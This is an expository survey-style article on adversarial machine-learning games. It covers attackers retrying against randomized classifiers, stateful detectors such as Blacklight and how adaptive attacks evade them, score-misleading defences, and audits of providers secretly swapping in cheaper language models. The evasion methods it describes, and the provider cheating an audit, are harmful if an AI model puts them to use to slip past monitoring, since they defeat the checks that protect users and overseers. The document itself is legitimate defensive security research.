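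A long series of attacks may be treatable as one even if the defence changes, as long as it changes slowly. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) study a defender who learns from attacks. A patient attacker then has a reason to attack badly at first to mislead the defender. If the defender waits D rounds before using what it has seen, an attacker with discount factor γ will give up at most γ^D/(1 − γ) in any round to mislead it, where payoffs range from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 51 rounds keeps this below 0.05. The attacker then behaves almost as if each round were the only one, but the defender is slower to respond to new attacks.

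If each detection carries a fixed penalty and the attacker continues either way, being caught doesn't change his future. He can then treat each attack separately, and the original one-shot payoff is correct with that fixed penalty included. This no longer holds if the penalty shrinks with each detection. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) gives an example from services that run language models for customers. A provider puts down a deposit S and can save Δ per round by secretly running a cheaper model. An audit catches the cheating with probability c, and the provider then forfeits a share α of the remaining deposit. The usual security test is only whether the expected penalty cαS is at least Δ.

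That test is sufficient if the provider forfeits the whole deposit and has to leave. A cheating provider's total income then has the same form as V above, with c in place of π, and honest work pays better because the provider keeps its ordinary fees. If the provider forfeits only part of the deposit, each detection leaves it less to lose next time, while the saving from cheating stays the same. Shang and colleagues prove that the expected penalty must then be at least Δ(1 + δcα/(1 − δ)). With c = 0.01, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, this is about 4% more than the usual test requires. The gap may be larger in practice, because they estimate that 0.5–1.5% of providers leave each day, which implies a daily δ of about 0.985 to 0.995 and a gap of roughly 13–40%.

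The condition that attackers are independent matters most for the defender's calculation. Ending a fraudster's career saves the bank money only if nobody takes the fraudster's place. If a new fraudster inherits the stolen cards each time, the share of requests that are attacks stays the same, and the saving in the last row of the table is no longer assured. If attackers share what they learn from their failures, the bank will also want to change its π, which makes π less stable.

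A known probing cost is easy to include, but its effect depends on how often the attacker pays it. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) separates an attacker's initial costs from ongoing costs, which grow with the number of attacks. An ongoing cost reduces the payoff from every attack. An initial cost doesn't change which input he chooses, but if it exceeds V, he doesn't attack at all. A fraudster who has to spend $300 to learn π would not do so for a single attack worth $100, but he would for a series of attacks worth $1,000 in total.

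### When the stakes vary

The formula also assumes that every success is worth the same. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, study an attacker with a secret way into a computer system, which the target may discover once the attacker uses it. They think the stakes are roughly constant for criminals who exploit stolen card data, and that these criminals should strike as soon as possible and for as long as possible. The stakes for states vary widely, so states may do better to wait.

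In one of their examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and a gain next year is worth 0.9 of a gain now. The secret has a 40% chance of surviving a year in which the attacker uses it and an 80% chance if he doesn't. His best plan is to strike only when the stakes are at least 3, which makes the secret worth 5.77 to him. When the stakes are 2, striking is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 = 4.08, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.77 = 4.15. The reduction still works if waiting counts as one of his options.

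A series of attacks can also build up to one large gain. Von Stengel's example is someone who steals nuclear material in small amounts until he has enough for a bomb. Suppose there are four periods and one inspection, and the penalty for being caught in the theft that would complete the bomb equals the bomb's value. By von Stengel's formula, the thief expects 60% of that value if a single theft is enough, but only 20% if he needs three and the first two are worth nothing by themselves. A defender has to know how many thefts the thief has completed to calculate what the next one is worth to him, though in von Stengel's game the best inspection strategy is the same whatever that number is.

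### A large theft, malware and bulk spam

A thief who plans to make one large transfer and disappear fits the one-shot model well. He has no later attacks to protect, so δ = 0 and the formula reduces to A(1 − π). The defence only has to stay the same between his last probe and the transfer. The condition about detection may not hold, however. If the bank blocks the transfer and freezes the only account he controls, his attempt is over, but a thief with a hundred stolen cards can try another.

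Malware in an app store fits the opportunity-cost argument better than a one-off theft. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that when the store removes a malicious app that makes money from advertisements, the app's owner loses future income and the store can show the advertisements in legitimate apps instead.

Because the owner keeps the reward from the period in which the store catches him, his career is worth A/(1 − δ(1 − π)). With the amounts and probabilities from the bank example, the three options would be worth $1,000, $364 and $610. The cautious option is still the best, but the most aggressive one moves from last to second. The reduction becomes less reliable if the store updates its scanner often, or if the owner has several apps with code so similar that detecting one may expose the rest. If he can open a new developer account, detection costs him about as much as setting it up,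 which may be far less than δV.

Bulk spam fits the one-shot assumption poorly, even if the payoffs are changed so that a blocked message earns nothing. A spammer loses almost nothing when a message is blocked, and he can still send the next one. With a stationary filter and a fresh draw for each message, he could treat every message as a separate one-shot game, and sending a million would multiply his profit without changing which version is best. But real spam filters often learn from the messages they receive, so a large mailing can change π before it is finished. If the filter keeps the same draw for the whole mailing, the spammer can also learn from the first few messages whether the rest will get through.

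## What if a blocked attacker can simply try again?

A fraudster with a hundred stolen cards may lose nothing when the bank blocks a payment. He takes the next card and sends the same $500 again. If the bank keeps π the same and makes a fresh draw for every payment, at least one of N tries gets through with probability

1 − π^N.

In the three-payment example, the bank blocks $500 payments with probability 0.8. A single try succeeds 20% of the time, but ten tries produce at least one success 89% of the time. To keep the chance of at least one success in ten tries at 20%, the bank would have to block $500 payments with probability 0.978, which is close to blocking all of them.

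Retries matter most when the fraudster needs only one success. If he can keep the money from every payment that passes, each try is still worth $100 on average, whatever amount he sends. But if he plans to disappear after his first success, he can keep trying $500 and can use his last try on $100, which always passes. The next table extends the example to this case, with one such fraudster for every 99 legitimate payments.

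| Free tries | Fraudster's expected gain from the mixture | Bank's total loss with the mixture | Bank's total loss if it always flags $200 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $169 | $209 |
| 2 | $180 | $249 | $209 |
| 5 | $336 | $405 | $209 |
| 10 | $446 | $516 | $209 |

With two tries, the mixture is already worse than the fixed threshold. With ten, it is worse than having no filter, which would cost the bank $500. In this example, no mixture beats the fixed threshold once the fraudster has two or more free tries. Any chance that a large payment will pass increases what he can expect to gain, because he can still take $100 if it is blocked.

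### The Nag Factor

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker wants at least one misclassification and can query the classifier with little effort or risk. He submits the same input repeatedly and only needs to see the classifier's answer.

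They tested this on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to several copies of a picture, classifies each copy and picks the most common label. They compared it with a version that uses the same noise for every prediction. For each CIFAR-10 test picture, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, grouped the results into simulated predictions, and calculated how likely the defence was to classify the picture correctly on every try.

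The randomized version became less accurate as the attacker made more tries, while the fixed-noise version's accuracy stayed the same. This happened at every number of noisy copies tested, including the 100 that the method's inventors used. Even some unaltered pictures were misclassified if the attacker submitted them often enough.

Suppose a randomized classifier gets each of 100 pictures right 90% of the time. With fixed noise, it gets about 90 right, and the same ones on every try. With fresh noise on each try, it gets only about 35 right ten times in a row. This advantage of fixed noise holds only on average, though Lucas and colleagues state it as if it applied to every picture. If the fixed noise happens to favour the attacker on a particular picture, he succeeds every time.

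### How much protection the noise provides

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, and argue that removing it does not weaken a defence. In their results for smoothing, the fixed and randomized versions resisted deliberately altered pictures equally well once the vote included about five noisy copies of each picture. A defence based on an energy model, which nudges each picture towards the kind it was trained on, also did almost equally well with and without fresh noise.

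The results for DiffPure are less favourable to Lucas and colleagues' argument. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. Defences that clean the input are called purification defences. Under a strong attack, the classifier got 88% of pictures right with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single fixed pattern. The attack therefore succeeded 33% of the time with the fixed pattern, nearly three times as often as the 12% with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that 67% is still most of 88%.

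Fresh noise is therefore better against an attacker with one try, but fixed noise may be better against one who keeps trying. If every picture had the same 88% chance of surviving each try, accuracy over repeated tries would drop below 67% on the fourth. In practice, some pictures are harder to attack than others, so fresh noise would keep its advantage for longer.

Fixing the noise can also invalidate the certificate that randomized smoothing can provide, which guarantees that no alteration below a certain size will change the prediction. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee no longer holds if the attacker knows the fixed noise, though in their tests knowing it hardly helped the attacker.

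### Tests since 2024

Later work on purification finds that randomness contributes much more to robustness than the 2023 figures suggest. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that randomness is the main source of these defences' robustness, most of which disappears once the attacker knows all the random values. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that when the noise was fixed and the attacker could design his changes for it, accuracy on attacked pictures fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet.

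These drops are much larger than the one from 88% to 67%. The attacks and models differ, but there may be another reason. Lucas and colleagues describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random component. Liu and colleagues tested a similar defence that also adds noise during cleaning. It kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, but lost most of it when the attacker also knew the noise added during cleaning.

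On retries, however, the newer studies agree with Lucas and colleagues. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, found that nearly half of the attacked pictures (46.3%) fooled DiffPure on some tries but not on others. DiffPure's robustness was 59.6% when the attacker had one try, but only 41.7% of pictures survived ten tries. (The paper's labels for these two figures appear to be swapped.) Even on unaltered pictures, the classifier averaged 91% accuracy but got only 77% of them right on all ten tries. Wang and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness over ten tries requires at least ten trials per picture.

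Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, fixed errors in how earlier attacks calculated their changes. With their corrected attack, only 17.19% of CIFAR-10 pictures defended by DiffPure survived ten tries. They propose classifying several independently cleaned copies and taking a majority vote, which raised the figure to 39.45%. That figure is for a single vote, but an attacker could resubmit the picture for another. Another of their attacks, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3% even with voting.

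Voting works by making the defence less random. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that with more copies, the classifier becomes more reliably right on pictures it usually gets right and more reliably wrong on those it usually gets wrong. If the bank took a majority vote of eleven draws, it would block $500 payments 98.8% of the time, and an attacker would have only an 11% chance of getting at least one of ten tries through. But the bank would block honest customers' $500 payments just as often, so it would lose most of what it gained by randomizing. A vote would change nothing for $200 payments, which the bank blocks half the time.

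The evidence since 2024 therefore confirms that retries seriously weaken randomized defences, but contradicts the claim that the randomness added little protection. Almost all of it comes from image classifiers, so it is a poor guide to how often retries succeed against payment or spam filters.

### Why the game models recommend randomizing

The game models reach a different conclusion because they limit retries or penalise detection. Roussillon and Loiseau's attacker has one attempt, and Dritsoula and colleagues' attacker incurs a penalty each time the defender detects him. The single-attempt assumption is also common in other areas of security. According to *Fully Randomized Pointers* (2024), most defences against memory errors in software implicitly assume that the attacker gets one attempt and that the attack ends when the program does.

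In the bank example, it is easy to work out how expensive a block has to be. The bank caps the fraudster's gain at G by blocking a payment of A with probability π = 1 − G/A. If he keeps sending the same amount until it passes, he can expect π/(1 − π) = (A − G)/G blocks along the way. If each block costs him c, his expected gain is

A − c·(A − G)/G.

When each block costs the fraudster c = G, his expected profit is G for every amount above the cap. If he tries $500 payments, he expects four blocks at $100 each before one goes through, which leaves him with $100. The one-shot model has the same effect without an explicit penalty, because a blocked fraudster loses the chance to make another attempt worth G. If the bank can't stop him from trying again, each block has to cost him $100 to have that effect. If each block costs him only a $20 stolen card, he expects to make $420.

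A block may also end the attack only some of the time. Let d be the probability that a blocked fraudster can't return. If he keeps trying whenever he can, he eventually succeeds with probability

(1 − π)/(1 − π(1 − d)).

For $500 payments, the attacker's chance of eventually getting one through is 20% if every block ends the attack, 50% if one block in four does, and 71% if one in ten does. A small risk of being stopped at each block doesn't hinder him much, because with unlimited tries he would need only five on average.

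The same risk matters more when success takes many tries. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) considers an attacker who has to get through two defences. Each try at a defence has a 2% chance of success, and a defence stays broken once he has beaten it. He can expect to fail 98 times before he has beaten both. If each failure carried a 1% risk of detection, he would have only a 37% chance of getting through 98 failures undetected.

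### Lockouts, fees and delays

An account lockout limits the number of tries. If the bank freezes an account after three blocked payments, a fraudster sending $500 from that account succeeds 49% of the time. That is much lower than with unlimited tries, but still more than twice the one-shot rate. With ten accounts, he gets thirty tries and almost certainly succeeds.

A lockout is therefore only as good as the bank's ability to tell that several accounts belong to the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that when attackers can retry, a language-model service needs additional protection, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones. Kassis and colleagues point out that blocking someone after about ten attempts makes sense for logins, but not for spam or phishing filters that keep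 no record of earlier messages.

Honest customers also retry blocked payments. Under the bank's mixture, a customer making a genuine $500 purchase has a 51% chance of being blocked three times in a row. A lockout would then freeze her account, which would probably annoy her far more than a single declined payment. A bank that introduces lockouts should therefore raise its estimate of the cost of a false alarm, and may have to randomize less.

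A fee has the same drawback. The bank can't reasonably charge customers $100 for each payment it wrongly declines. It could take a deposit and return it when a customer proves the payment was genuine, but this would require staff time and drive some customers away. Fees are more practical where legitimate users rarely get blocked, or where the cost falls mainly on people who need many new accounts.

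A delay gives the bank or the cardholder time to react, though it doesn't change the chance that any one try succeeds. Suppose the bank makes a blocked customer wait a day, and one in ten stolen cards stops working each day. For a fraudster with only one card, d = 0.1, and his expected gain from trying $500 drops from $500 to $357. If half the cards stopped working each day, it would drop to $167. A fraudster with a hundred cards can use another one while he waits, so the delay has to apply to him and not just to the card.

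### Tying the draw to the input

The bank can also stop identical retries without penalizing anyone. It computes the threshold for each payment from the payment's details and a secret key, using a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. A fraudster's first $500 payment still has a 20% chance of success, but if the bank blocks it, sending exactly the same payment again will always fail.

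Keyed draws also prevent an attacker from detecting randomness by repeating probes. In experiments described in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker submitted each probe several times and discarded those that got inconsistent answers, which raised the success rate of his attacks by 16.7%. With keyed draws, identical probes always get the same answer, so repeating them doesn't reveal which inputs are borderline.

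But once the bank has chosen the key, the classifier is a fixed rule, and the fraudster can try different inputs to find one that gets through. If the function uses the exact amount, $499.99 gets a different draw from $500. Ten payments a cent apart then have the same 89% chance of at least one success as ten fresh draws. If the function uses the card number, switching cards has the same effect.

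The bank could leave out details that are easy to change, for example by ignoring the card number and rounding amounts to the nearest $100. The fraudster then gets one draw for $500 and one for $200. If he tries $500, then $200, then $100, he expects to make $220. Including false alarms, the bank loses $289 per fraudster, which is less than the $516 it loses when he has ten fresh draws but more than the $209 it loses with a fixed threshold. Once one fraudster finds that $500 passes, everyone he tells can send $500 until the bank changes the key. Changing the key often would limit this, but every change gives the fraudster a new draw for each amount.

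All of this assumes the key stays secret. Liu and Wei's results show how valuable secrecy can be when the attacker can study a copy of the system but not query the original. Their classifier got 77.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures right when the attacks were designed for a different fixed noise pattern, but only 23.7% when the patterns matched. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) warns that attackers can target the source of randomness in machine-learning systems, and that machine learning often has different requirements for randomness than cryptography does. A bank that relies on a keyed draw should use a cryptographic function and protect the key as it would a password.

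Even if the key is perfectly protected, a fraudster can change the amount by a cent and try again. To stop that without rounding, the bank has to keep a record of earlier attempts and recognize when a new payment is nearly the same as one of them.

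## What if the defender can see the probing?

When an attacker probes a live service, a stateful defence can look for signs of probing in the record of earlier queries. The defender may then be able to stop the probing before the attacker has learned what he needs.

Probing is often conspicuous. An attacker searching for the boundary between flagged and passing inputs changes his input slightly, looks at the answer and changes it again, so his queries resemble one another. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, ran eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs. A spam or fraud filter will also flag many of the attacker's queries, about half in an efficient search, because he learns most from a query when both answers are equally likely.

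### A history for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first stateful defence against query attacks on image classifiers. Such defences typically have four parts, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023): a classifier, a method of summarizing each query, a store of past queries and a similarity threshold. Chen and colleagues' version handles each new picture as follows:

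1. A neural network reduces the picture to 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it to give similar-looking pictures similar numbers.
2. The defence finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below the threshold, the defence reports an attack. It can then clear the account's history and cancel the account.

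They set the threshold so that the defence would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if users submitted them in random order.

In tests on CIFAR-10, an attack called NES needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but an attacker who lost an account at every detection would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered picture.

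Both results work out to one detection every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate possible because the defence needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts again after each detection. Even at that rate, each account received 50 answers before the defence reacted. In Li and colleagues' later tests, the fastest attacks on CIFAR-10 needed only 1,000 to 1,400 queries, or about 20 to 27 accounts. An attacker who never sends more than 50 queries from any account avoids detection.

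Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguised their queries. Every disguised version of NES still triggered at least 100 detections on average. Against the heavier disguises, comparing the neural network's summaries of pictures produced six to eight times as many detections as comparing the pictures pixel by pixel.

### When a flagged query costs more

Chen and colleagues measure the attacker's cost by how often the defence detects him, because each detection costs him an account. A service can also react to the classifier's own flags, for example by suspending a sender after several blocked messages. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr likewise treat flagged queries as more expensive than ones that pass. If a passing query costs c_p and a flagged one costs c_f, the total is

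c_p × (queries that pass) + c_f × (flagged queries).

The best search then depends on the ratio of the two costs. Suppose the attacker wants to find a filter's exact limit, which is a fixed whole-dollar amount between $0 and $1,023. This is the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where each flagged query is a broken egg. The next table shows how many queries the best search needs in the worst case.

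| Most flagged queries he can afford | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 1,023 |

An attacker who doesn't mind being flagged needs ten queries, and the filter will flag about five of them. If he can tolerate only one flag, he may need a hundred times as many queries. Penalties for being flagged therefore lengthen the search without preventing it, and the extra queries give a stateful defence more data for detecting it.

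Unequal costs also affect whether a fraudster should use trial payments to find the bank's threshold for the day. If every trial costs him the same, he makes none if that cost exceeds $80. Suppose instead that passing trials are free and each flagged one costs him f. His best plan is to try $200 and, if it passes, to try $500. The bank flags 0.8 trials on average under this plan, so he expects $210 − 0.8f, compared with $100 if he strikes at once. Trials are then worse than striking at once only if f exceeds $137.50. To deter him, a bank that can penalize only flagged trials therefore has to set a higher penalty per trial than one that can penalize every trial.

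### Comparing fingerprints across accounts

Blacklight, a defence by Li and colleagues, compares each query with every recent query, whoever sent it, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker.

The difficulty is speed. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture directly with a million others. With a million CIFAR-10 pictures in store, Chen and colleagues' method would take about 240 times as long as the classification itself. Blacklight instead compares short fingerprints:

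1. It adds a secret random pattern to the picture and rounds the pixel values to a coarse scale, which removes most tiny changes.
2. It lines up all the values in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs for a CIFAR-10 picture.
3. It converts each run into a number using a cryptographic hash function and a secret value, so that outsiders can't predict the result.
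4. It keeps the top 50 of these numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. If the fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint, it rejects the query.

Changing one value in the picture affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. On average, three such changes replace about one number in the fingerprint, so two nearly identical pictures have nearly identical fingerprints.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image collections, and it detected every attack. Detection took at most nine queries on average for seven of the attacks, and 18 to 42 for the Boundary Attack. Blacklight flagged more than 96% of the queries in those seven attacks, and between 64% and 95% of the queries in the Boundary Attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

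An earlier version of the paper, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), compares Blacklight with Chen and colleagues' defence on CIFAR-10. The older defence detected every attack but fewer than 2% of the attack queries, and attackers who kept opening new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight reduced their success rate to zero by leaving most of their queries unanswered.

### Memory and false alarms

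A Blacklight fingerprint takes up at most 1,600 bytes, so a million of them need about 2 GB. (The 2020 version of the paper gives 160 bytes, but its formula of 32 bytes for each of 50 numbers gives 1,600.) Li and colleagues report that Facebook's content moderation handles 300 million images a day. Fingerprints for that many images would take up to about 480 GB a day.

Storage is limited, so the defender clears the record every day or two. An attacker can wait for each clearing before he continues. In the 2020 tests, the fastest attack that did this had to wait for 1,092 clearings on average, which would take about three years at one a day. Few filters stay unchanged for three years, so much of what the attacker learned at the start would be out of date. But that attack got roughly one useful answer per clearing, so an attack that needed only 100 answers would take about three months.

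Blacklight rejected fewer than 0.1% of legitimate pictures from the four collections. On photographs from Flickr, the rate ranged from 0.03% for pictures labelled "fly" to 1.01% for "snail", even after Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates.

These rates are low, but attacks may be rarer still. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and the defence rejects 98% of attack queries and 0.1% of legitimate ones. About nine out of ten rejected queries would then be legitimate. Rejecting one picture harms a user much less than cancelling their account, which is one reason Li and colleagues chose to reject queries instead of banning senders.

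A payment filter would need a different measure of similarity. Honest customers may buy the same coffee every morning, so nearly identical payments are normal. A bank would have to look for more suspicious patterns, such as a run of one-dollar payments on different cards from the same device.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Li and colleagues' early tests included attackers who knew about Blacklight and disguised their queries. Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded. But an attack counts as detected if the defence recognizes any part of it in time, so this doesn't show that rejecting the recognized queries would have stopped the attacker.

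In the same tests, Blacklight did worse when the attacker could alter the picture more. With alterations up to four times the usual limit, it detected only 40% of attacks for two of the five methods. Reducing the required match from 25 numbers to 15 raised detection to 95% for one method but left the other at 40%. The change also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.0% to 0.74%.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) adapted existing attacks to stateful defences and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. The defences they discuss include both Chen and colleagues' detector and Blacklight, along with a similar image defence called PIHA and a malware detector for industrial networks. *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adapted attacks got past Blacklight,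 though the attacker needed to see which queries it rejected.

An attacker who sees his query rejected learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. The similarity check is itself a classifier with a threshold, so he can probe it just as he probes the original classifier. Chen and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and suggested waiting for a random number of queries before banning an account, so that the attacker wouldn't know exactly which query had triggered detection.

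An attacker can avoid detection by keeping his queries just different enough from each other. The defender can respond by lowering the similarity at which queries are rejected, but this causes more false alarms, because legitimate queries sometimes resemble each other by chance. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both problems to comparing each new query with individual earlier ones.

Two papers from 2026 report further failures of Blacklight. It detected none of the attacks that used Liu and colleagues' new hard-label method. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) got past it with a simple attack that, unlike Feng and colleagues', didn't need to probe the defence extensively. They blame Blacklight's fingerprints, which make it fast but only approximate how similar two pictures are, so an attacker can exploit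 the error.

Lee and colleagues propose a defence with two stages. The first collects similar queries, using hidden randomness and a looser standard of similarity than earlier defences. The second looks at the classifier's confidence scores over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which should leave a pattern in the scores. That pattern should distinguish an attack from similar but harmless queries, such as surveillance camera frames, which aren't chosen in response to the classifier's answers.

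Lee and colleagues report that their defence detected essentially all attack sequences, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, while a leading rival detected 97% with a false-alarm rate of 42%. Their defence also withstood Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks. A 6% false-alarm rate is still high for a busy service. It can't be compared directly with Blacklight's 0.1%, though, because Lee and colleagues evaluate sequences of queries. Their method also assumes that the scores of legitimate frames are independent over time, which seems doubtful for a camera pointed at a slowly changing scene.

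Blacklight's zero success rate is therefore a result about the attacks of 2022. Nobody should expect the same protection from it now.

### Answers that mislead a search

A defender can also answer the attacker's queries in ways that mislead his search. This is easiest when the service returns a confidence score for each label. The attacker tracks the margin, which is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. He keeps changes that reduce the margin, and once it falls below zero, the classifier's label changes.

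*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding random noise to every query. How well this works depends on how large the noise is compared with the changes the attacker makes when probing. But the noise can also change the label an ordinary user receives.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022) avoids this by altering only the scores. Its defence, AAA, divides the possible margins into intervals. In the simplest version, the reported margin rises within each interval as the true margin falls, so the attacker discards his best changes. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 queries per picture, a classifier with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under attack, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence.

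But an attacker can learn as much from a signal that is always reversed as from a true one. The version of AAA that replaced the simple one therefore reports a margin that rises in some parts of each interval and falls in others. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) found that an attack adapted to this version still cut the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%.

The Dashed Line Defense makes the direction of the signal unpredictable. Suppose the true margin L lies in an interval that starts at b and has width τ, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1. The service reports one of two values:

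- b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b), which falls as L falls, or
- b + hτ − h(L − b), which rises as L falls.

Which one it reports depends on which of many narrow bands L is in. The next table applies the formulas to a steadily falling margin, using Fu and colleagues' illustrative settings of τ = 8 and h = 0.3.

| True margin | Reported by the simple AAA | Reported by the Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
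| 6.8 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.60 |
| 5.2 | 2.8 | 0.84 |
| 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.48 |

The attacker is making steady progress, but he can't reliably tell that from the last column. Fu and colleagues report that on ImageNet their defence kept classifiers more accurate under attack than AAA or random noise did, even against the most damaging adaptive attacks they tried.

The reported margin always stays within the same interval as the true margin, so the defence hides small improvements but not large ones. Wider intervals hide more, but they also distort the scores more, by up to τ, which is a drawback for legitimate users who rely on them.

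The defence never changes the label, so it has no effect on an attacker who sees only labels, such as a card tester or a spammer. To mislead such an attacker, the defender would have to give wrong answers, some of them to honest users.

### Tuning attack and defence against each other

AAA and Blacklight did well against the attacks their designers tested but much worse against attacks designed with the defence in mind. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that a defence's test results mean little unless the attacker is as good as possible, so they train the attacker and the defender against each other.

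In an Adversarial Markov Game, the attacker and defender interact one query at a time, and each sees only the other's actions, which are the attacker's queries and the defender's answers. The attacker learns by reinforcement, meaning that he tries out strategies and repeats what succeeds. He has to tune his search and its disguise together, because too much disguise makes the search less effective and too little makes it easy to detect. The defender learns in the same way how to respond to suspicious queries.

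A deployed defence usually stays fixed, which puts it at a disadvantage against an attacker who can learn his best response to it. In Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, adaptive attackers eventually got past fixed defences, and defeated Blacklight even without seeing which queries it had rejected. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' own defence, which can mislead the attacker instead of openly rejecting his queries, fully withstood Feng and colleagues' attacks. But those attacks depend on visible rejections, so an attacker trained against the new defence is a harder test.

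In a shorter paper, *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) argue that even a classifier trained to resist attacks needs two further abilities to defend itself fully. It must be able to give an answer other than its most likely label, since an attacker who always gets truthful answers can complete his search. It must also keep a record of past queries, because an attacker and an honest user can send the same query, and only their earlier queries distinguish them.

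This standard is stricter than that of the one-shot models. Roussillon and Loiseau's defender lets the attacker complete his search and limits what he can gain from it. A bank that can cap the gain at an acceptable level may not need to stop the probing. Capping the gain is harder with a fixed image classifier, because a completed search gives the attacker an input that works every time.

### Probing that leaves no record

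A defender can log only the queries that reach the service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence can't detect an attacker who prepares the input entirely elsewhere. The next table shows how realistic it is to assume offline probing in each case.

| Where the attacker probes | What the service can see | What remains of offline probing |
|---|---|---|
| An exact private copy | Only the attack | All of it |
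| A substitute trained on other data | Only the attack | Free and invisible, but he learns π only approximately |
| A substitute trained on the service's answers | The queries used for training, then the attack | Free and invisible once training ends |
| The service, through many accounts with separate histories | Many short histories | Invisible, but not free |
| The service, through many accounts with a shared history | All his queries together | Little, unless he can disguise them |

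Even an exact copy doesn't guarantee that the deployed classifier will stay the same, or that the attacker will strike only once.

A substitute is less reliable, because an input that fools it may not fool the original. Li and colleagues note that such attacks work much less well on large models, or when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Like Chen and colleagues, they recommend combining a stateful defence with a classifier trained to resist inputs designed using other models.

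If the attacker trains his substitute on the service's answers, the defender may notice him collecting them. Some methods of copying a classifier send long runs of similar queries, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes stateful defences that have detected them.

An attacker can defeat a defence that tracks each account's queries separately by spreading his queries over many accounts, but he has to pay for the accounts. At $5 each, 24 accounts would cost $120, which the one-shot model can include as an initial cost.

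## What if both sides keep adapting?

The one-shot model assumes the classifier stays fixed while the attacker probes it and strikes. In practice, a bank updates its rules as new frauds appear, and fraudsters change their methods in response. The bank has to find a good rule while attackers exploit whichever one it is using. Its success depends mostly on whether the attackers look ahead and on which side adapts faster.

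### Learning the cap as attacks arrive

Roussillon and Loiseau start with attackers who don't look ahead. The defender updates π after every request, and each attacker knows the current π and sends his best response to it.

Learning algorithms are usually judged by their regret, which is the learner's total loss minus what the best fixed rule would have lost on the same inputs. This comparison is misleading here, because attackers would have sent different inputs if the rule had been different. Stackelberg regret lets them respond to the alternative rule as well:

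The defender's regret after T rounds, R(T), is its expected loss over those rounds minus the lowest expected loss it could have had by using a single strategy π in every round, with attackers responding to π.

Suppose the bank in the three-payment example always flags $500 payments and nothing else, so fraudsters send $200. Over 1,000 requests, ten of them attacks, the bank loses $2,495. If the attacks had stayed the same, the best rule would have been to flag only $200 payments, which would have cost $594 in false alarms. The bank's ordinary regret is the difference, $1,901. But if the bank had flagged only $200 payments, fraudsters would have sent $500, and it would have lost $5,594. The best rule against fraudsters who respond is the randomized one with a cap of $100, which costs $1,693, so the bank's Stackelberg regret is $802.

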